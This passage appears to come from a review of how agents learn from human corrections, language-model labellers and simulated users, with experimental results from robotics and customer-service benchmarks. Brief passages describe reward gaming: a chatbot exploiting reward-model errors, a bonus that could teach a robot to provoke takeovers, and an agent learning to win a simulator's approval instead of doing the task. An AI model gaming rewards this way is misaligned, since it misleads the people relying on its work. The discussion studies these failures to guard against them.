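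In DAgger, an early algorithm, an expert had to give the right action for every situation the robot reached. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) notes that this is too much work for a person, so the expert was usually another program. *HG-DAgger* (2018) reduced the work by letting the person decide when to take over and when to hand back control. It adds to the training data only the movements made while the person is in control.

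The person still has to watch the robot all the time, and a count of takeovers doesn't measure that effort. Other systems let the robot ask for help when it seems to be in trouble, so the person doesn't have to keep watching. But *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, points out that these requests are only as reliable as the estimates that trigger them. If a robot is heading for the stairs but is confident in its path, it won't ask for help.

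Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded mediocre corrections from people who were familiar with steering robots remotely. The person's movement was better than the robot's own in 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the person and task. In 30% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal than it was when the person stepped in. Choosing when to step in is a separate skill from steering, and a person can be good at only one of them.

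Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore treat a correction as a hint about where to explore. Their method, Q-OIL, adds a small bonus to the reward for every step the person steers. With an ordinary table of values, this would teach the robot to make the mistakes that cause takeovers. If the bonus is 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.9, such a mistake gains 0.09 in value. Q-OIL prevents this with two sets of values. The set that guides the robot includes the bonus for the current step, but takes the value of all later steps from a second set that excludes bonuses.

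When a two-armed robot learned to put a bottle in the side pocket of a backpack, a person controlled it for 18% of the training steps with Q-OIL and 25% with a method that had no bonus. After training, the robot completed the task in 50% of attempts with Q-OIL and in none with the other method.

### Sharing the controls

Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, tried to make corrections easier by keeping the robot's policy active while the person steers. The robot carries out a mixture of the two movements:

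movement = (1 − α) × person's movement + α × robot's movement

At α = 0 the person has full control, as in an ordinary takeover, and at α = 1 the robot does. The system recalculates α continuously. The robot gets more control if its intended direction is similar to the person's, if the situation resembles its training data, and if the person pushes gently.

Suppose the person and the robot are steering in the same direction and the robot's confidence is 0.9. If the person pushes at 20% of full strength, the formula in the paper settles at α = 0.84, so the robot has most of the control. At 80%, α falls below 0.001 and the person has almost complete control. If they are steering in opposite directions, even a light push gives the person control. In a simulated coffee-making task, people typically regained control within 0.20 seconds, compared with 0.15 seconds for a full takeover and 1.15 seconds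 for a fixed half-and-half mixture.

Fourteen non-experts tried blended control and full takeover on a real robot arm. Some put a can in a cupboard, and others scooped almonds into a bag. Each person completed two sets of five trials with each kind of control.

Smith and colleagues report their results as Bayes factors, which measure how many times as likely the data are if the methods differ than if they don't. A factor of 3 means three times as likely, and the researchers treat anything between a third and 3 as inconclusive.

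| Measure | Bayes factor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish, successful trials only | 13.32 | Faster with blending |
| Steps spent intervening | 20.48 | Fewer with blending |
| Success while correcting the robot | 0.63 | Inconclusive |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 0.54 | Inconclusive |
| How smooth the control felt | 0.26 | Evidence against a difference |

Blending reduced the time people spent at the controls, but the study doesn't show whether it made the work feel easier. The smoothness result is surprising because the robot's movements did change less abruptly with blending when people took over and let go. People may have been too focused on the almonds to notice.

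The paper's main results on robot learning come from different data. Two of its authors, both experienced operators, supplied five rounds of corrections with each method.

| Task | Blended control | Full takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Scooping almonds | 50% | 15% |
| Stowing a can | 70% | 40% |

Each figure comes from 20 test attempts, so these gaps are about 2.5 and 2 standard errors. Blending also led in every earlier round, so chance is a less likely explanation. However, the operators knew which method they were using and had designed one of the methods themselves.

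Smith and colleagues trained separate robots on the non-experts' corrections. Blending again did better than full takeover in three of four comparisons, but both methods produced smaller improvements than they had with the authors' corrections. With full takeover, non-experts' corrections reduced the robot's success at scooping almonds to zero. Lack of skill may not explain the whole gap, because the authors used a virtual-reality controller and the non-experts used a small 3D mouse. The results in the second table came from the authors' corrections, so designers should not expect non-experts to match them.

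### One demonstration in place of a supervisor

*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) automates the takeovers with a system called AutoSERL, which compares the robot's position with a single recorded demonstration. If the robot strays more than 2 centimetres from the part of the demonstration it should have reached, AutoSERL steers it back, unless that would mean going backwards. If the robot gets stuck near the object for 20 steps, AutoSERL returns it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. In the main experiments, these interventions stopped once the robot had completed an attempt with fewer than ten of them.

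GUIDE's stand-in continued a person's ratings after the person left. AutoSERL also stands in for a person, but it provides corrections, and it follows fixed rules instead of learning from earlier corrections. Its designers wrote the rules after studying when people step in.

The table compares AutoSERL with HIL-SERL, a method that starts from 20 demonstrations and needs an operator to watch and take over during training. The table shows the shortest training time after which the robot succeeded in all 50 test attempts.

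| Task | AutoSERL (minutes) | HIL-SERL (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting a USB plug | 8 | 6 |
| Inserting a power plug | 8 | 8 |
| Hanging up a clothes hanger | 33 | 48 |
| Hanging up correction tape | 25 | 60 |
| Hanging up a spoon | 35 | 70 |
| Opening a drawer | 45 | 45 |

AutoSERL took 154 minutes in total, compared with 237 for HIL-SERL, and its automatic corrections worked at least as well as an operator's on most tasks. With AutoSERL, the person gave one demonstration instead of 20 and didn't have to stand ready at the controls.

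But somebody still had to choose two points on the demonstration, one where the robot is safe and one where it is in firm contact with the object. People also marked success by hand to provide the reward, which is much easier than steering but still takes attention. Liu and colleagues justify the system by the tiredness, uneven reactions and cost of human operators, but they ran no user study and didn't measure workload. They also didn't test whether a non-expert could give a good enough demonstration and choose the two points. Bıyık argues in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* that demonstrations by remote control are out of reach for most everyday users.

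The tasks were also simple in that each involved a single object in a fixed place, except in one test that moved the plug's starting position by up to 3 centimetres. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that one demonstration can't show a robot how to recover when a task can go wrong in many ways.

In the plug task, the robot shortened a 99-step demonstration to 54 steps, as its designers wanted. If the porter demonstrated the canteen route, the delivery robot could also shorten its trip once the help stopped, by going over the landing.

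## Language models standing in for people

AutoSERL needed handwritten rules for when to step in and a recorded demonstration of each task. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can stand in for a person on a new task with little more than a written description. Researchers use these models as labellers, which compare two pieces of behaviour as the Atari contractors did, and as simulated users, which talk to the agent, for example as a customer who wants to return a parcel. A bad labeller teaches the agent the wrong goal, while a simulated user can make the agent's job too easy even when it has the right goal.

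### Adding noise to imitate disagreement

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, used language models to imitate people who choose the better of two chatbot answers. Their simulated labellers agreed with the majority of three people on 65% of comparisons, about as often as a fourth person did (66%). Labelling 1,000 pairs this way cost about $12, instead of $300 with human labellers.

GPT-4 with a single set of instructions agreed with people about as often, but it was too consistent. When a chatbot trains on people's labels, its answers improve for a while and then get worse, because it starts to exploit errors in the reward model. With GPT-4's labels, the answers never got worse, so a researcher would have concluded that longer training is always better. Dubois and colleagues therefore created 13 labellers from different models and instructions, and reversed 25% of their answers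 at random. This lowers agreement with the majority from 65% to about 58% (0.65 × 0.75 + 0.35 × 0.25), but it reproduced the decline.

The noisy labellers were useful for comparing training methods but not for training a finished chatbot. Their labels ranked methods almost as people's labels did, with a rank correlation of 0.98, or 0.94 counting only the models the team had trained itself. But people preferred the chatbot trained on human labels to a reference model 55% of the time, compared with 50% for the one trained on GPT-4's consistent labels and 43% for the one trained on the noisy labels. Before any training on preferences, the figure was 44%.

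### Labelling a robot's movements from text

In *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model*, Tu, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robot arms on eight tasks, such as pressing a button or opening a drawer. Their system, RL-SaLLM-F, turns each ten-step clip into a list of coordinates for the gripper, the object and the target. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, reads two lists and a description of the task and chooses the better clip.

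Early in training, both clips usually show an arm wandering about, and the labels were poor. On the button task, only 58.2% matched a scripted teacher's. Tu and colleagues made two changes:

- **Asking twice.** The system repeats each question with the clips in the opposite order and keeps the label only if the model chooses the same clip again. This raised the match to 64.8%. A model that always chose whichever clip came first would contradict itself every time and lose all its labels. A model that misread the movement in the same way twice would pass.
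- **Imagining a better attempt.** The language model also writes a list of coordinates that starts in the same place and does the task better. The system automatically labels this path as better than the real clip. The path needn't be physically possible, because the system uses it only to train the reward model. With both changes, the match rose to 72.3%.

The language model stayed the same throughout, so the second rise probably happened because the robot had improved and was producing clips that were easier to tell apart.

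After at most 2,000 queries per task, the agents did about as well overall as agents trained by the scripted teacher. They did better at pressing the button and opening the drawer, but learned more slowly on some other tasks. The button result is surprising because 28% of the labels for that task contradicted the reward, and Cao and colleagues found that reversing 15% at random almost always made a standard algorithm fail at pressing a button. Many of the language model's errors were probably on close pairs, where they do little harm, and the imagined paths may have made up for other errors.

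### Adding a judge that looks at pictures

A list of coordinates makes it hard to tell whether a peg is lined up with a hole. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PRIMT*, therefore used two judges, one that reads the coordinates and one that looks at selected images from each clip. The system asks each judge several times, with the clips in varying order, and takes a majority vote. It calculates the judge's confidence as

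confidence = ½ × average stated confidence + ½ × share of votes for the winner

The average covers only the answers that agree with the vote. If four of five answers favour clip A and their average stated confidence is 0.9, the result is 0.45 + 0.40 = 0.85.

When the judges disagree, the system gives more weight to the image judge if the clips look very different, and to the text judge if one movement is much jerkier than the other. If both judges have low confidence, it records no preference. It combines these rules with probabilistic soft logic, in which a condition such as "high confidence" can be partly true, so no single threshold decides the label.

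The language model also writes short programs that produce 200 example attempts before training starts, so the judges have something better than random movements to compare. Later it makes a good attempt slightly worse, for instance by adding a pause before the grasp. Because the two versions differ in only a few steps, the reward model can learn which steps mattered.

On eight simulated tasks, agents trained this way did nearly as well as agents trained by a scripted teacher, and did better on two of them. On a harder task with two arms, they succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 78% for agents trained by the scripted teacher. A real arm using a policy learned in simulation lifted a block in seven of ten attempts and stacked a block in six of ten.

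### No people among the judges

Neither Tu and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues checked their labels against people. Both teams measured accuracy by agreement with the programmed reward. The *PRIMT* paper also compares its costs and results with those of human labelling, but it didn't use human labellers to get the human figures. Wang and colleagues estimated the cost of human labelling at $1,000 to $2,000 per task by multiplying 20,000 labels by 5 to 10 cents each, compared with about $80 to $124 for the language models. They used the scripted teacher's results to represent the quality of human labels.

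The cost estimate is reasonable, but the assumption about quality may be wrong. In the walker experiment by Metcalf and colleagues, agents trained with feedback from a crowd scored clearly differently from agents trained with feedback from a script. A language model's labels could match the script's but not people's, or the reverse. Tu and colleagues themselves suggest that their scripted labels may not reflect what people want when two clips are similar. Asking people to judge a few hundred of the same pairs would show how much this matters.

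### How this differs from an oracle

Designers can use a language model where nobody has written a reward, whereas an oracle needs a formula for success before training starts. The model needs only a description of the task and a way to turn behaviour into text or images. It may also draw on knowledge that a reward leaves out. For example, it might rank the delivery robot's route with stairs below the other route because its training text describes many falls. But it would lack the information that the porter has seen a trolley fall on this particular landing.

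The disadvantage of using a language model is that nobody can list its errors in advance. The scripted teachers in *B-Pref* make the mistakes their designers chose, at a rate the designers set. A language model's mistakes can depend on the wording of the question, the order of the clips and the version of the model. In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026), several small models were poor at comparing paths through a grid because they miscounted how often each path visited the goal. GPT-4.1, which could write and run a short program to do the counting, labelled all 100 test pairs correctly. The program fixed one known error, but a script could have done the counting anyway, and nobody can check labels this way when no formula defines success.

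The labeller's errors may also appear in the behaviour it judges. In both robot systems, the same model judges clips and writes examples. If the model is wrong about which way a handle turns, its examples will turn the handle the wrong way and its labels will favour them. The same can happen when the agent is a language model trained on much the same text as its judge. An oracle's reward can be badly designed, but it isn't affected by the agent's errors.

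### 451 people and 31 simulated customers

The best evidence on simulated users comes from customer service. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used τ-bench, a set of 165 airline and shop tasks in which a language model agent can look up and change orders or bookings and must follow company policy. Normally another language model plays the customer, following written instructions such as "book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle". Zhou and colleagues gave the same instructions to 451 people in the United States and to 31 simulated customers. The agent was GPT-5.2 for everyone, and it wasn't learning.

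The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers, so it failed about two-fifths less often with the easiest simulator than with people. With most general-purpose models, the agent succeeded more often than it did with people. It succeeded less often with four models that other researchers had trained to behave like people, apparently because those models had trouble following the instructions.

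Zhou and colleagues created the User-Sim Index to measure how closely a simulator resembles people. The index runs from 0 to 100 and is the average of six scores. Four cover the customer's behaviour: style, how the customer gives information, clarification and reactions to errors. The fifth measures how close the agent's success rate with simulated customers is to its success rate with people, on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth compares the ratings that simulated customers and people give the agent afterwards.

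Each behaviour score averages several comparisons of the form

similarity = 100 × 2 × (smaller rate) ÷ (sum of the two rates)

The table applies this formula to some of the published rates for GPT-4o.

| Share of the customer's turns | People | GPT-4o | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% | 7 |
| Includes a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% | 48 |
| Expresses uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | 67 |
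| Switches to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% | 61 |

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the whole index, while different groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. The behaviour scores compare averages, so a simulator whose customers all behave identically can still score well on most of them, even though it violates the principle that simulated users should vary as real ones do.

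### What made the simulated customers easy

Simulated customers volunteered information. In one task, a person wanted to return an air purifier and, when asked for identification, typed only a name and a postcode. The agent had trouble finding the account, and the conversation took eight turns. When GPT-4o played the same customer, it answered in full sentences, mentioned it didn't have the order number, and finished in three turns.

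Simulated customers also cooperated when the agent made mistakes. In another task, the agent brought up the wrong booking. The person replied "Wrong reservation" twice. The simulated customer apologised, asked for help finding the right booking, and told the agent to add three bags to a booking that didn't match the trip. Changing the request in this way lets the agent move on without solving the problem that a blunt objection raises.

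The evidence on frustration is weaker. Zhou and colleagues report that real customers sometimes complained ("This is ridiculous") while simulators redirected politely. But when they counted emotional words on a subset of 50 tasks, they found them in 1.3% of turns for both people and GPT-5-mini. Annoyed people may write less, which a count of emotional words can't detect. The counts also cover the whole conversation, not just the turns after an error.

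The study shows that simulated customers behave differently from human ones and that agents succeed more often with them, but it doesn't show how much each difference in behavior contributes. Varying only how much information a simulator volunteers, while keeping its goals the same, would help separate the causes. The human participants may also have been more careful than real customers, because the researchers used a language model to screen out careless ones. In a check, the model rejected 6 of 40 conversations that one of the researchers had judged acceptable. If impatient participants were more likely to fail the screening, the gap between simulated and real customers is larger than the study found.

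The success rates depend on an automatic check of the final database, and people often disagreed with its results. They judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check. In 33% of those that passed, they said the agent had failed or only partly succeeded. Ratings from simulated customers didn't resolve the disagreement, because they were too favorable about the experience. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more human-like than people did, by 55% of the scale's range, although it was slightly stricter than people about whether the task was done.

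### A simulator that fits some people better than others

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria complete 18 of the shop tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. Polite expressions appeared in 39.2% of the simulated customer's turns and 19.9% of people's. The simulated customer also asked questions roughly twice as often as people did.

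The researchers sorted the tasks into six levels of difficulty and, at each level, measured the gap between the agent's success with people and its success with the simulated customer. The average gap is the calibration error. The table gives the results for people aged 18 to 34.

| Group | Calibration error (points) | Agent's success with people |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
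| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

Across all ages in the United States, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The calibration errors were 11.7 and 20.3 points, respectively. The first group were all white and the second all Black, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from that of other differences between the groups. Politeness doesn't explain the gap, because both groups used polite expressions in about 19% of turns. Differences in success between countries weren't statistically significant.

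Average success rates can be similar even when calibration errors are this large. The agent succeeded 50% of the time with the simulated customer and 45.2% of the time with Americans overall. But on the hardest tasks, it never succeeded with the simulated customer and succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On one set of moderate tasks, it succeeded 60% of the time with the simulated customer and 39.0% of the time with people.

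Part of this pattern would appear even if the simulator were perfect. The researchers defined the hardest tasks as those the agent failed in all five simulated runs. An agent that completes a task 15% of the time has a 44% chance of failing it five times in a row, and the task would then look easier with any new customer, human or simulated. Running the simulator again on the same tasks would show how much of the error comes from sorting them this way. The sorting would affect all the groups alike, so it doesn't explain why the simulator fits some of them better.

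Seshadri and colleagues also examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24.5% of those with people, which the customer usually caused. A designer who tests only with simulators will therefore spend too much time on the agent's execution and too little on helping customers who misread the instructions or leave something out.

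### Comparing 24 simulators with thousands of conversations

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) examines the whole range of user behaviour instead of averages. The researchers took 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, extracted each user's goal, and had 24 simulators pursue the same goals with a language-model assistant. Another model described how each user behaved, including how they made requests, gave background and responded. The researchers sorted these descriptions into 500 clusters and compared how often real and simulated users' behaviour fell into each.

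Their main measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the proportions match and rises the more they differ. Two sets of real users with similar goals differed by 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. The closest simulators differed from real users by about 0.25 on coding and 0.41 on writing. On coding, even Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the closest, rarely produced terse messages or blunt orders, and added too much friendliness and thanks. Some of the gap may be because the real users had been talking to different assistants.

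Bigger models didn't always behave more like people. A simulator's quality also depended on the task. HumanLM-opinion, a model trained to imitate people, was among the best on coding but scored only 46.9 on the customer-service index. A designer therefore can't assume that the most human-like simulator in one study will work in another setting.

Many of the simulators also resembled one another, especially within a model family, so an agent's success with five of them may be little more informative than success with one.

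### The case for using them anyway

Simulated users make it possible to run tests that would be too slow and expensive with people. Zhou and colleagues collected three human conversations per task, or 495 in all. Running each of the 31 simulators three times on every task takes 15,345 conversations. A designer can also test an unfinished agent overnight and fix obvious faults, such as failing to find an order, before volunteers spend time on it.

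Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people try a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain. If the agents rank in the same order in both tests, the simulator is good enough for comparing them, even if every success rate it gave was too high. Using several simulators also helps. Seshadri and colleagues got success rates from 67.0% to 75.9% for the same GPT-4o agent when they changed only the model that played the customer.

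### Remedies that work in places

Prompting had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration after errors. Polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11% on the same tasks. But expressions of uncertainty nearly doubled, to about twice the human rate, and emotional words became less common rather than more. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

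When Seshadri and colleagues asked their simulator only to limit its politeness, the calibration error fell by 6.2 points for Indian participants and 4.9 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulator a typical name and a city from the participants' country lowered the error by 7.9 points for India but raised it by 8.6 for Kenya. With only 18 tasks, some of these changes could be due to chance.

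**Combining simulators** helps when their faults differ. Suppose half of real users are terse, one simulator is terse 20% of the time, and another is terse 80% of the time. Picking between them at random for each conversation gives the correct rate of 50%, but combining two simulators that are both terse 20% of the time leaves the rate at 20%. Mehri and colleagues found that mixing Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.4 lowered the divergence from real users on coding to 0.226, from 0.246 for the better of the two alone. Real users also differ from each other, and the mixture removed about a tenth of the divergence above that level. Claude Haiku 4.5 and gemma-4-31B-it behaved alike, and mixing them gave a worse result than using gemma alone.

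A newer approach is to give the simulator **better descriptions of users**. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) trained a small model to describe a person, based on a conversation, so that a simulator could reproduce their behaviour. Across 700 conversations, simulations were more faithful when they used this model's descriptions than when they used descriptions by GPT-5.5, a much more general model.

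### From testing an agent to training one

Most of these measurements come from agents that had already been trained. During training, the simulated user's replies are part of the environment, and the agent adapts to them. A bias that would only inflate a finished agent's test score could therefore change what an agent learns.

Suppose a customer-service agent can search for an order immediately or first ask for the order number. Searching immediately works only if the customer has already given the number. Asking first leads to success 95% of the time, but the extra turn carries a penalty of 0.1, so the expected reward is 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85.

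| Who the customer is | Gives the number unprompted | Value of searching | Value of asking | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator A | 90% | 0.90 | 0.85 | Never ask |
| Simulator B | 80% | 0.80 | 0.85 | Ask |
| Person | 40% | 0.40 | 0.85 | Ask |

Both simulators are at least twice as forthcoming as the person, but an agent learns the wrong policy only from simulator A. An agent that already asks would also score 95% with all three customers, so testing that agent wouldn't reveal this problem. A designer therefore can't use the size of a gap in testing to judge how much harm the same simulator would do in training.

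*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that an agent can exploit a simulator that agrees with its mistakes, and learn to win approval instead of completing the task. If the customer who accepted bags on the wrong booking also supplied the reward, the agent would have no reason to check bookings. A separate database check would penalise the mistake but miss much of what people care about.

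Some evidence suggests that training with simulated users can work. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes UserRL, a set of training environments with simulated users. A mid-sized open model trained in them did better than proprietary models, and tests with real people confirmed the result. But researchers have only begun to compare simulators by the agents they produce. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes itself as the first systematic study of how the choice of simulator affects a trained assistant's ability to work with people.

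Resembling people may matter more for a simulated user than for a labeller. In *AlpacaFarm*, imitating people's inconsistency made the labels worse for training, because random reversals only obscure which answer is better. An agent, however, has to learn to deal with vague customers. *MIMESIS* (2026) trained a simulated user on human conversations and on 13 realistic behaviours. Agents trained with it did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 when tested on nine unfamiliar simulated users. But all nine were language models, so an agent could do well with every one of them and still struggle with a human customer who types only a name and a postcode.
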